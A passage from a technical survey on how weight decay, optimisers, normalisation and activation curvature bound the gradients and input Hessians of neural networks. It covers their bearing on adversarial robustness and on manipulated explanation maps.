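∇g(x)ᵀ = W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾,

where D⁽ˡ⁾ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes σ′ of the units in layer l. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. If Σ₁ denotes the largest value of |σ′|, then

‖∇g(x)‖₂ ≤ Σ₁ᴸ⁻¹ · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖₂ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖₂.

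For ReLU, Σ₁ is 1, so the bound depends only on the weights. Because the norms multiply, lowering each of ten norms by 10% lowers the bound by 65%. The bound also holds with Frobenius norms, because they are never smaller than spectral norms. Dombrowski and colleagues use that version in their 2020 paper because it connects directly to weight decay. The weight decay penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is λ/2 times the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, plus a term for the biases if the decay includes them.

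### The bound on the Hessian

Their Theorem 1 extends the argument to curvature. Let Σ₂ be the activation curvature, max|σ″|. The derivation differentiates the gradient once more:

1. The gradient is a product that contains every layer's weights and the slopes σ′.
2. By the product rule, its derivative is a sum with one term for each layer m, in which the slope σ′ at layer m becomes σ″.
3. By the chain rule, that term gains an extra factor, the derivative of layer m's pre-activations with respect to x. This factor contains W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ᵐ⁾ a second time, along with m − 1 more slopes.
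4. Taking norms and counting factors, the weights of layers 1 to m appear twice and those of later layers once, with L + m − 2 slopes and one second derivative.

The result is

‖H‖_F ≤ sum over m = 1, …, L of [ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖_F² ⋯ ‖W⁽ᵐ⁾‖_F² · ‖W⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾‖_F ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖_F · Σ₁ᴸ⁺ᵐ⁻² · Σ₂ ].

The early layers appear twice because they affect curvature both by setting how quickly a unit's pre-activation changes with x and by carrying the resulting change in the activation function's slope back to the input.

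For three layers with Σ₁ = Σ₂ = 1, the bound works out as follows.

| Layer m | Product of norms | All norms 2 | All norms 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ‖W⁽¹⁾‖² · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ · ‖W⁽³⁾‖ | 16 | 5.1 |
| 2 | ‖W⁽¹⁾‖² · ‖W⁽²⁾‖² · ‖W⁽³⁾‖ | 32 | 7.6 |
| 3 | ‖W⁽¹⁾‖² · ‖W⁽²⁾‖² · ‖W⁽³⁾‖² | 64 | 11.4 |
| Sum | | 112 | 24.1 |

Lowering every norm by a quarter cuts the Hessian bound by 79% and the gradient bound by 58%, from 8 to 3.4, so the limit on curvature tightens faster than the limit on steepness. The theorem also assumes an activation function on the last layer. A logit has none, so σ″ is zero there and the last term of the Hessian bound disappears. The bound is then 48 before the norms are lowered and 12.7 after.

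Dombrowski and colleagues also measured both sides of this relation. They trained a six-layer convolutional network with softplus activations (β = 10) on CIFAR-10 at each of five strengths of weight decay.

| λ | Accuracy | Weight norm | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 30.0 | 504 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 86.4% | 22.9 | 299 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 88.8% | 11.2 | 91.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 86.1% | 4.8 | 9.5 |
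| 10⁻² | 80.4% | 3.5 | 5.4 |

From the first row to the fourth, the weight norm fell by a factor of 6.2 and the Hessian norm by a factor of 53, with no loss of accuracy. If every layer's norm had fallen by a factor of 6.2, the bound would have fallen by a factor of more than 300,000, because each of its terms is a product of at least seven norms. Some of the fall in the Hessian norm may reflect smaller logits rather than a straighter function.

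### Kinks in ReLU networks

For ReLU the constant Σ₂ is infinite and the Hessian bound is useless. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore follow the gradient along a path from x to a perturbed input x′. The gradient changes only at kinks, the creases where a unit switches on or off. If the unit is in layer m, the size of the jump is the slope of the output with respect to that unit times the gradient norm of the unit's pre-activation. The slope contains the weights of layers m + 1 to L, and the gradient norm those of layers 1 to m, so no jump exceeds the product of all the layers' norms. Adding up the jumps gives

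‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖₂ ≤ sum over kinks crossed of ‖W⁽¹⁾‖_F · ‖W⁽²⁾‖_F ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖_F.

The paper squares each norm in this inequality, but the triangle inequality does not hold for squared norms. For example, two jumps of size p in the same direction make a change of 2p. The square of that change is 4p², but the squares of the two jumps add up to only 2p².

For the function from the background section, f(x) = 5 + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two layers have Frobenius norms √3 and √2, so crossing one kink can change the gradient by at most √6, or about 2.45. Crossing the line x₁ = x₂ changed the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of norm 1.41, which is within this bound.

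On longer paths, summing over the kinks adds little because the same product of norms already bounds the gradient at x and at x′. The gradient therefore cannot change by more than twice that product, however many kinks lie between the two points. A useful limit for many kinks would need the actual size of each jump. Smaller weights lower the limit either way, so the argument for weight decay also applies to ReLU networks.

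### Why the bounds are loose

Much of the slack comes from using Frobenius norms. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, called its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A 256 × 256 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm 16. Three such layers give a Frobenius bound of 4,096 on the gradient, even though none of them stretches its input.

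The product of the layers' spectral norms can also overestimate a network's steepness. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the activation functions apply their full slope to it. For example, two layers with diagonal entries (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have a product bound of 4, but together they form the identity, which has a norm of 1. These gaps compound in deep networks, which helps explain why the upper and lower bounds for ResNet-50 in the previous section differ by 40 orders of magnitude.

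Weight decay also multiplies all singular values by the same factor, so much of its effect falls on directions that hardly matter for steepness. Other methods control the largest singular values directly. Spectral weight decay shrinks only the top singular value, and spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) introduces a "spectral soft cap", which approximately clips every singular value above a chosen maximum and leaves small ones nearly unchanged.

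### Optimisers and enforced Lipschitz bounds

Whether weight decay guarantees anything about the spectral norm depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, replaces each update with a nearly orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all close to 1. With learning rate η, one step can therefore raise the spectral norm by at most about η, while weight decay lowers it by the fraction ηλ:

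‖Wₜ₊₁‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖Wₜ‖₂ + η.

The two effects balance at a norm of 1/λ. A matrix whose norm starts below this value stays below it, apart from small errors in the orthogonalisation. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises another derivation of the same constraint, by Sfyraki and Wang, in which Muon with decoupled decay is a stochastic version of the Frank–Wolfe method. The allowed set contains the matrices of spectral norm at most 1/λ. Each step replaces the current matrix with a weighted average of itself and a matrix on the edge of this set, so weights that start in the set stay in it. AdamW does not control the spectral norm of its updates, so the same argument does not bound the spectral norm of its weights.

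The ceiling is very high at ordinary settings. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, prove a version of the result that allows for orthogonalisation errors. They train with λ = 0.0005, at which each layer's norm could reach 2,000 and the product for three layers could reach 8 billion. They describe the result as a structural property rather than a tight certificate, and note that Muon does not always produce smaller spectral norms than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Muon also had no advantage over SGD when they adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 45.8% with SGD, 43.9% with Muon and 39.6% with AdamW.

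Newhouse and colleagues tried to make the bounds small enough to be informative. They trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. At a given validation loss, networks trained with Muon had lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained with AdamW. One CIFAR-10 network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619 at the same clean accuracy of about 45%. These two networks differ in both optimiser and constraint, so weight decay alone does not account for the gap.

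Transformers needed design changes before any finite bound was possible. Standard self-attention, the operation that mixes information between positions in a text, has no global Lipschitz constant. A standard residual connection, x + block(x), can double the bound at every layer even when the block has Lipschitz constant 1. Newhouse and colleagues therefore rescaled the attention scores, replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, and removed layer normalisation.

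With these changes, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A constrained network that matched the baseline's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, but its largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The network evidently operates far from the bound's worst case on ordinary text.

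### The weights at the start of training

The final norms also depend on where training begins, which is the subject of Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. They consider gradient descent towards a local optimum with weights W\*. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate small enough, one step can at most double the distance to that optimum, so after t steps a layer's norm is at most 2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖, where W₀ are its initial weights. Putting this into the product bound shows that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε changes the output by at most

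ε times the product over all layers of (2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖).

Smaller initial weights lower this limit, but it soon becomes too large to be useful, because the factor 2ᵗ in every layer passes 1,000 after ten steps. Ennadir and colleagues count t in epochs and take this growth as a reason why longer training makes networks more vulnerable. The limit supports that reading only weakly, because it assumes a worst case in which every step moves away from the optimum. If the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), the influence of W₀ fades with time, but the losses of deep networks are generally not convex.

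The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Ennadir and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST from several standard initialisations. The networks had similar accuracy on clean images, but under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1, the accuracy of the best and worst differed by around 60 percentage points. In graph neural networks that classify nodes, such as papers linked by citations, larger initial weights made attacks more successful.

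Weight decay slowly weakens this dependence. Yan and colleagues' bound multiplies ‖W₀‖ by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, the factor by which weight decay alone shrinks a weight over t steps.

### Batch normalisation

A smaller weight matrix does not give a tighter bound when batch normalisation follows the layer. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number α scales its pre-activations, their mean and their standard deviation by α, and the normalisation cancels the factor. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concludes that the L2 penalty makes these weights small without making the function any simpler. In the trained network, steepness depends on the weights divided by the stored standard deviation, a ratio that α does not change. Standard residual networks use batch normalisation, so a ceiling on their raw weights, such as Muon's, does not limit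 how steep they are.

Weight decay still affects how such a network trains. Write w = αv, where v has length 1. The function depends only on v, but the gradient with respect to w is 1/α times the gradient with respect to v. An SGD step on w with learning rate η is therefore a step on v with the effective learning rate

η_eff = η/α² = η/‖w‖².

Smaller weights thus mean larger effective steps. The weight norm settles where growth from gradient steps balances shrinkage from weight decay. Scaling w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and each gradient step increases ‖w‖² by η²G/‖w‖², where G is the squared gradient norm at ‖w‖ = 1. Decay reduces ‖w‖² by about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. Setting the two equal gives ‖w‖⁴ = ηG/(2λ), so the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², is proportional to √(ηλ), and quadrupling λ doubles it. (Van Laarhoven prints √(η/λ), but the paper's formulas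 for η_eff and ‖w‖ give √(ηλ).)

Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. Combinations of η and λ with the same effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error, and λ had almost no influence when the weights were rescaled to length 1 after every step. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule with decay. This difference explained nearly all of decay's benefit to ordinary test accuracy. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a result by Li and Arora that an exponentially growing learning rate can replace weight decay for weights whose scale does not matter.

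A different effective learning rate can lead training to a steeper or flatter function, and the product bounds do not predict which. Weight-space sharpness does not determine this either, because it does not bound the input Hessian. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that decay slowed the growth of this sharpness during training. In one fully connected network, the sharpness settled near 80, while a standard estimate predicted about 100.

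### Smaller logits with the same decision boundary

Even without normalisation, weight norms can shrink while every prediction stays the same. Halving the last layer's weights and biases halves the logits, so no decision boundary moves and the same perturbations succeed. Galloway and colleagues note that the same happens in a ReLU network without biases when all layers shrink together. ReLU(cx) equals c·ReLU(x) for positive c, so multiplying each of L weight matrices by c multiplies the logits by cᴸ. For ten layers and c = 0.9, the gradient and the product bound both fall by 65%, but the network is no more robust.

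Prediction sensitivity depends on the gap between the logits relative to their slope. As in the linear case, weight decay can improve this ratio only through how training responds to the smaller weights. Smaller logits give less confident probabilities, so correctly classified examples keep contributing to the loss, and the network can lower that loss only by separating the classes better for the same weight norms.

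A low Lipschitz bound alone is not evidence of robustness, because dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 without changing which class the network predicts. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks of Newhouse and colleagues, the constrained one gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, which smaller logits alone could explain. But it also kept more of its accuracy as the ℓ2 attack budget grew, which rescaling the logits cannot explain.

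## How the shape of the activation function sets curvature

The activation curvature max|σ″| is the only factor in the previous section's Hessian bound that doesn't come from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian has a simple exact formula, which shows the role of σ″ more precisely than a norm bound does.

### The Hessian of a two-layer network

Let f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the weights of the hidden layer and w₂ the output weights. Biases would only shift the pre-activations, so the formulas omit them. If rᵢ is the i-th row of W₁, written as a column, hidden unit i has the pre-activation aᵢ = rᵢᵀx and contributes w₂ᵢσ′(aᵢ)rᵢ to the input gradient. Moving x by a small δ changes aᵢ by rᵢᵀδ and the unit's slope by about σ″(aᵢ)rᵢᵀδ. Adding up the resulting changes in the gradient over all units gives

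H(x) = Σᵢ w₂ᵢ σ″(aᵢ) rᵢrᵢᵀ = W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix.

Each unit bends f only along its own weight vector. The amount of bending depends on the second derivative at the unit's current pre-activation, its output weight and the square of its incoming weights. Taking norms gives

‖H‖₂ ≤ max|σ″| · maxᵢ|w₂ᵢ| · ‖W₁‖₂².

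The gradient sensitivity example in the background section used a softplus unit with β = 10 and incoming weights (1, −1), for which σ″(0) = 2.5. The shift δ = (−0.01, 0.01) changes the unit's pre-activation by −0.02. The gradient therefore changes by 2.5 · (−0.02) · (1, −1) = (−0.05, 0.05), which matches the change from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525) given there.

An activation function with low curvature limits the curvature of the network, but a network can be linear even if its activation function is highly curved, because units with output weights of opposite sign can cancel each other's curvature. For example, softplus(a) − softplus(−a) = a for any β, so two highly curved softplus units can combine into a linear function.

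Singla and colleagues use the two-layer formula to argue that activation curvature matters for robustness, though they offer this as intuition, not as proof of a monotonic relationship. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with four different smooth activations, they found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was larger for activations with higher curvature. This suggests that activation curvature affects input curvature, but the four functions also differ in shape, and each network learned its own weights.

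### Activation curvatures compared

The table adds three functions to those in the background section. Mish is x · tanh(log(1 + exp(x))), which looks much like SiLU. LiSHT is x · tanh(x), which is close to |x| away from zero. ELU equals x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones. In the formulas, s is sigmoid(βx) for softplus and sigmoid(x) for SiLU, φ is the standard normal density, and t(x) = tanh(log(1 + exp(x))).

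| Function | Second derivative | Largest at | Activation curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | βs(1 − s) | x = 0 | β/4 |
| SiLU | s(1 − s)(2 + x(1 − 2s)) | x = 0 | 0.5 |
| Mish | 2t′ + xt″ | x ≈ −0.09 | 0.644 |
| GELU | φ(x)(2 − x²) | x = 0 | 2/√(2π) ≈ 0.80 |
| ELU | exp(x) if x < 0, 0 if x > 0 | just below 0 | 1 |
| LiSHT | 2(1 − x tanh x)/cosh²x | x = 0 | 2 |
| ReLU | infinitely narrow spike at 0 | x = 0 | unbounded |

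*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) gives 0.362 for Mish, which differs from the value here. Mish is x · t(x), where t(x) = tanh(log(1 + eˣ)), so its second derivative at zero is 2t′(0). Since t(0) = tanh(log 2) = 0.6 and t′(0) = (1 − 0.6²) · ½ = 0.32, the maximum must be at least 0.64. A value of 0.362 would also put Mish below SiLU, but Singla and colleagues rank it above SiLU.

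Most of these functions have a fixed curvature, but scaling the input makes it adjustable. Swish, x · sigmoid(βx), has curvature β/2. Yu and colleagues obtain it by differentiating softplus and multiplying by x, and repeating the operation gives a third function with curvature β. Each application doubles the second derivative at zero. They can use the three functions to change the shape while holding the curvature fixed, or the reverse.

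The maximum of softplus's second derivative does not measure how wide the bend is. The area under the second derivative is always 1, so a lower peak is also wider. If a perturbation moves a pre-activation by Δ, the slope of softplus can change by at most tanh(βΔ/4). For β = 10, this limit is 0.05 when Δ = 0.02 but 0.99 when Δ = 1, so a large enough shift can switch a softplus unit on or off almost as completely as a ReLU.

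Area is also the more useful measure for leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs. The function's second derivative is infinite at zero no matter how small the kink is, so Singla and colleagues use the difference between the two slopes as an approximate curvature.

### Softplus as an averaged ReLU

Softplus is what one gets by averaging ReLU over random shifts of its input. Let ε follow the logistic distribution with density

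p_β(ε) = β / (exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²,

a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation π/(√3β), or about 1.81/β. Then softplus_β(x) = E[ReLU(x − ε)]. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this in their 2019 paper by differentiating both sides:

1. ReLU(x − ε) has slope 1 when ε < x and slope 0 otherwise, so the slope of the average is the probability that ε < x.
2. For the logistic distribution, that probability is sigmoid(βx), which is also the slope of softplus.
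3. Both sides tend to 0 as x goes to minus infinity, so functions with the same slope everywhere must be equal.

Softplus is ReLU averaged over logistic noise added to its input, so its second derivative is the density of that noise. Its activation curvature, β/4, is the value of the density at zero. SiLU and GELU are not averages of this kind, because their second derivatives turn negative further from zero and a probability density is never negative.

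The same paper links softplus to SmoothGrad, an explanation method that averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the input. For a single unit, the theorem is

E[∇ReLU(wᵀ(x − ε))] = ∇softplus_{β/‖w‖}(wᵀx).

Only the component of the noise along w affects wᵀ(x − ε). The unit multiplies this component by ‖w‖, so the noise in the pre-activation is ‖w‖ times as wide, and the scalar result applies with β/‖w‖ in place of β.

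The proof assumes that the noise component along w is logistic. Independent logistic noise on every pixel does not generally satisfy this, because a weighted sum of logistic variables is not logistic. SmoothGrad normally uses Gaussian noise, which replaces the sigmoid in the averaged gradient with the normal distribution function Φ. With the best-matching β, the sigmoid and Φ differ by less than 0.01, so the approximation is good for one unit. The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods gave visually similar explanation maps for such networks.

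A softplus unit with weights w equals a ReLU unit averaged over input noise along w with a standard deviation of about 1.81/(β‖w‖). Halving either the weights or β doubles this standard deviation.

### Smoothness is relative to the size of the inputs

Two softplus functions with different values of β are the same curve at different magnifications:

softplus_{β₁}(x) = (β₂/β₁) · softplus_{β₂}((β₁/β₂)x).

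Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) use this identity to change β throughout a network without changing the function it computes. To replace β₁ with β₂, they multiply the first layer's weights and every bias except the last layer's by β₁/β₂. This scales all hidden activations by the same factor, so the middle layers' weights don't need to change. Multiplying the last layer's weights by β₂/β₁ restores the original output.

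Going from β = 10 to β = 1, for instance, makes the first layer's weights ten times as large and the last layer's a tenth as large. In a two-layer network, σ″ falls by a factor of 10, the squared incoming weights grow by a factor of 100, and the output weights fall by a factor of 10. Their product, and hence the Hessian, is unchanged even though the activation curvature fell from 2.5 to 0.25. The deep-network bound is also unchanged. We can therefore infer that one softplus network is smoother than another from its lower β only if their weights are of similar size.

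Weight decay penalizes this kind of compensation. If the first and last layers each have norm 1, their squared norms sum to 2 before the change and about 100 after. Weight decay also has a direct smoothing effect, because softplus_β(ca) = c · softplus_{cβ}(a). Multiplying the hidden layer's weights and biases by c = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to halving both β and the layer's output. In a ReLU network, the same change would only halve the output. Shrinking the last layer does not smooth the activation in either network.

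Training could in principle cancel a lower β with larger weights, but this did not happen in the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained from scratch. When they constructed equivalent networks by hand, changing β from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 1, the average weight norm rose in both cases and the norms varied more between layers. In the networks trained separately at different values of β, the weight norms were similar, and the fifth of the six layers always had the largest. The Hessian norms also changed with β, but would have stayed the same if training had cancelled its effect. The table gives some results for their six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

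| λ | β | Weight norm | Hessian norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30.0 | 504 | 85.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 39.1 | 84.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 11.2 | 91.7 | 88.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 10.6 | 16.8 | 85.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 10 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 86.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 77.6% |

Without weight decay, lowering β from 10 to 0.5 cut the Hessian norm by a factor of 13 while the weight norm hardly changed. With decay, the same change cut the Hessian norm by a factor of about 5, so the two methods partly overlap. Lowering β also reduced accuracy more with decay, by 8.5 percentage points at λ = 5 × 10⁻³ compared with 1.1 without decay. These results fit the identity, because small weights already keep the pre-activations in the gently curved part of softplus, and a lower β then leaves the units almost linear.

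One likely reason training did not undo the change is that gradient descent updates weights differently even when they compute the same function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested rescalings that leave a language model's function unchanged. In a 48-layer model, ordinary training and a comparison method called SAGGS+P ended 34.8 points apart in perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text. That result comes from one training run per setting and a different architecture, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

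### Normalised inputs

Batch normalisation gives β a more definite meaning, because training can then offset a lower β only by increasing the learned scale applied after the normalisation, not by increasing the incoming weights. Softplus has more than half of its maximum curvature where |x| < 1.76/β. If the learned scale is 1 and the pre-activations are roughly normal with variance 1, about 92% of them fall in this range for β = 1, 14% for β = 10, and 0.14% for β = 1,000.

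Srinivas and colleagues replaced the near-ReLU activations of their standard ResNet-18 with a softer softplus, which lowered its normalised curvature on CIFAR-100 from 271 to 70. The gradient norm fell only from 19.7 to 18.1, and accuracy stayed at 77.4%. They trained all their models with the same weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the activation function probably accounts for most of the drop in curvature.

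Normalisation layers can still make a network steep. Srinivas and colleagues first forced each normalisation layer to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but these networks tended to diverge or fail to train. The researchers then used a learned upper limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant and penalised the logarithm of that limit.

### Very small β and centred softplus

For inputs that are small compared with 1/β, softplus is approximately

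(log 2)/β + x/2 + βx²/8.

As β falls, the quadratic term disappears and the unit becomes a straight line with slope ½, which limits what the network can learn. Yu and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of normally trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 declined once the activation curvature fell below about 4 (β = 16 for softplus). In the network of Dombrowski and colleagues, which has no batch normalisation, β = 5 barely reduced accuracy at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Given the rescaling identity, we have little reason to expect one threshold to hold for both networks.

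The constant term causes a separate problem because it goes to infinity as β goes to zero. At β = 0.01, softplus(0) is about 69. Srinivas and colleagues point out that applying softplus repeatedly makes this worse. Starting from zero, n applications give log(n + 1)/β, which is about 240 for ten layers at β = 0.01.

Their remedy is centred softplus, which subtracts the value at zero:

s₀(x; β) = (1/β) log((1 + exp(βx))/2).

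Centred softplus subtracts the constant (log 2)/β from softplus, so it passes through the origin for every β, and repeated application leaves zero at zero. It approaches x/2 as β goes to 0 and ReLU as β goes to infinity, and its first and second derivatives are the same as those of softplus. For any positive β, biases in the next layer could absorb the constant, so centring does not enlarge the set of functions that a network with biases can compute. Centring does keep the activations and biases from becoming very large during training. When β is small, each unit is nearly linear and still halves its input, so ten such layers would shrink a signal by a factor of about 1,000 unless the weights or normalisation compensated.

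Because centred softplus behaves well at any β, Srinivas and colleagues let each layer learn its own β and add a penalty on the sum of the βs to the loss. They justify this with a bound on normalised curvature. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, |f″/f′| is at most the sum of each function's ratio |σ″/σ′| multiplied by the slopes of all the functions before it. For softplus, the ratio is β(1 − sigmoid(βx)), which never exceeds β. The ratio is unbounded for SiLU and GELU, even though their activation curvature is below 1, because both have a minimum at a negative input, where σ′ is zero but σ″ isn't.

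### Gated units

The formulas so far assume that each unit applies one function, with bounded first and second derivatives, to one linear combination of its inputs. Many recent language models use SwiGLU instead, as Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, note. A SwiGLU unit computes two linear combinations, p = uᵀx and q = vᵀx, and outputs p · SiLU(q). Its gradient and Hessian are

∇ = SiLU(q)u + p · SiLU′(q)v,

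H = SiLU′(q)(uvᵀ + vuᵀ) + p · SiLU″(q)vvᵀ.

The gradient grows without limit as p or q grows. The Hessian is also unbounded if u and v point in different directions, because p can then be arbitrarily large while q stays near zero, where SiLU″ is 0.5. SiLU's low curvature therefore gives no global bound for SwiGLU. If u and v are equal, the unit computes q² · sigmoid(q), which approaches q² for large positive q. The second derivative then stays bounded, but the slope still grows roughly as 2q.

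Weight decay may push units towards this quadratic case. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two weight matrices became steadily more aligned during training, and attributes this to prolonged weight decay, citing earlier work by Fishman and colleagues. The paper focuses on very large activations, which overflow low-precision number formats. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes the same amplification in gated units generally. Neither paper measures adversarial sensitivity, but the growing slope that amplifies activations would also amplify perturbations to them.

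Remedies for the overflow only partly restore the bounds. SwiGLU-Clip limits both p and the gate, which bounds the gradient but adds new kinks at the limits. Jiang and colleagues' PowLU grows almost linearly instead of quadratically when both inputs are equal and large. In practice they compute it as p times a function of q, so its derivative with respect to q is still proportional to p and unbounded.

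### Self-attention

Srinivas and colleagues leave self-attention out of their analysis, and a small example shows why a bound of this type fails for it. Suppose that three positions hold the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, and that the output at the first position is Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, where the weights pⱼ are the softmax of the scores x₁xⱼ. At x₁ = 0 all the scores are zero, so each weight is ⅓. Raising x₁ slightly changes the output in two ways. It changes the first term of the sum directly, at a rate of ⅓, and it shifts weight towards the larger numbers, at a rate equal to the variance of the three numbers. With x₂ = t and x₃ = −t, the derivative is

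⅓ + ⅔t²,

which has no upper limit. The second derivative can grow even faster, roughly as t³ when the numbers are not symmetric about their mean.

With only two positions, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, and the difference between their scores acts as β. The designer of a softplus network sets β, whereas in self-attention the sharpness of the transition depends on the input and on weights that change during training. In one attention layer studied in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, the largest score before the softmax rose from 4 to 10.

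## How curvature governs the stability of gradients

An attacker who wants to change a network's input gradient but not its prediction needs a place near the input where the gradient changes quickly. The input Hessian measures how quickly the gradient changes. Small weights and a smooth activation function limit the Hessian, so they should also limit this attack.

### Driving an explanation map to a chosen target

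Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 how far such an attack can go. They drew pairs of ImageNet images at random, computed a target explanation map hᵗ from one image, and perturbed the other image, x, until its own map resembled the target. The perturbed image x′ minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation map, g the network's output, and γ the weight on keeping that output unchanged. For most explanation methods they ran 1,500 steps of gradient descent on x′, clipping the pixels to valid values after each step. In most runs they also raised the β of the softplus copy from 10 to 100 along the way, so that the copy ended close to the ReLU network under attack.

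The main experiments used VGG-16, a pretrained 16-layer convolutional network, with 100 images for each of six explanation methods. These methods included the plain gradient, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes importance scores backwards through the layers using rules specific to the method. For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely matched the target maps. No predicted class changed, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. One manipulated map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The attack also worked on three other architectures and on the CIFAR-10 dataset.

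### Two bounds on the change in the gradient

An attack that holds the output exactly constant moves along the surface {x : g(x) = c}. Per unit of distance, the unit normal n = ∇g/‖∇g‖ changes by at most κ, the largest absolute principal curvature in the region. Adding up these changes along the shortest path within the surface gives

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖₂ ≤ κ · d(p, p₀),

where the geodesic distance d(p, p₀) is the length of that path. On a circle of radius r, κ is 1/r and an arc of length s turns the normal by an angle of s/r, so the bound is almost exact for short arcs.

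Dombrowski and colleagues relate κ to the network by bounding the Hessian of a softplus network by β times a constant that depends on the weights, then dividing by the smallest gradient norm in the region. This bound on κ is proportional to β, but it becomes weak wherever the gradient is small. The geodesic distance between two points can also be much longer than the straight-line distance. If the surface folds back on itself, two nearly identical images can have very different gradients even though the surface bends only moderately.

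The bound that Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2020 does not require a constant output. For a twice-differentiable g, the change in the gradient along any path γ from x to x′ is the integral of the Hessian:

∇g(x′) − ∇g(x) = ∫ H(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt.

If ‖H‖_F never exceeds H\*, the gradient changes by at most H\* times the length of the path. This holds for any path, so we can take the straight line, which gives a bound of H\*‖δ‖₂. Using the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm gives a tighter bound.

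The geodesic bound limits the direction of the gradient, while the path-length bound limits the gradient vector itself, including its length. Dividing every logit by 10 makes the path-length bound ten times smaller but does not change the geodesic bound. Since an explanation map shows relative importance, a network's path-length bound can be much smaller while its maps are just as unstable.

### A right-angle turn at constant output

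Neither bound applies directly to ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a network of two units,

g(x) = ReLU(w₁ᵀx) + ReLU(w₂ᵀx),  w₁ = (1, 1)/√2,  w₂ = (1, −1)/√2.

The weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The contour line on which the output is 1 runs as follows:

1. At (0.64, −0.78), only the second unit is on, so the gradient is w₂ = (0.71, −0.71). The contour runs up and to the right.
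2. At (0.71, −0.71), the first unit switches on, and the gradient jumps to w₁ + w₂ = (1.41, 0). The contour now runs straight up.
3. At (0.71, 0.71), the second unit switches off, and the gradient jumps to w₁ = (0.71, 0.71). The contour turns up and to the left.

The gradient has turned through a right angle while the output stayed at 1. The length of the vertical stretch is √2 times the output, so on the contour where the output is 0.01, the whole turn happens over a distance of about 0.014.

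The integral formula still works if we treat the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta. The Hessian is then

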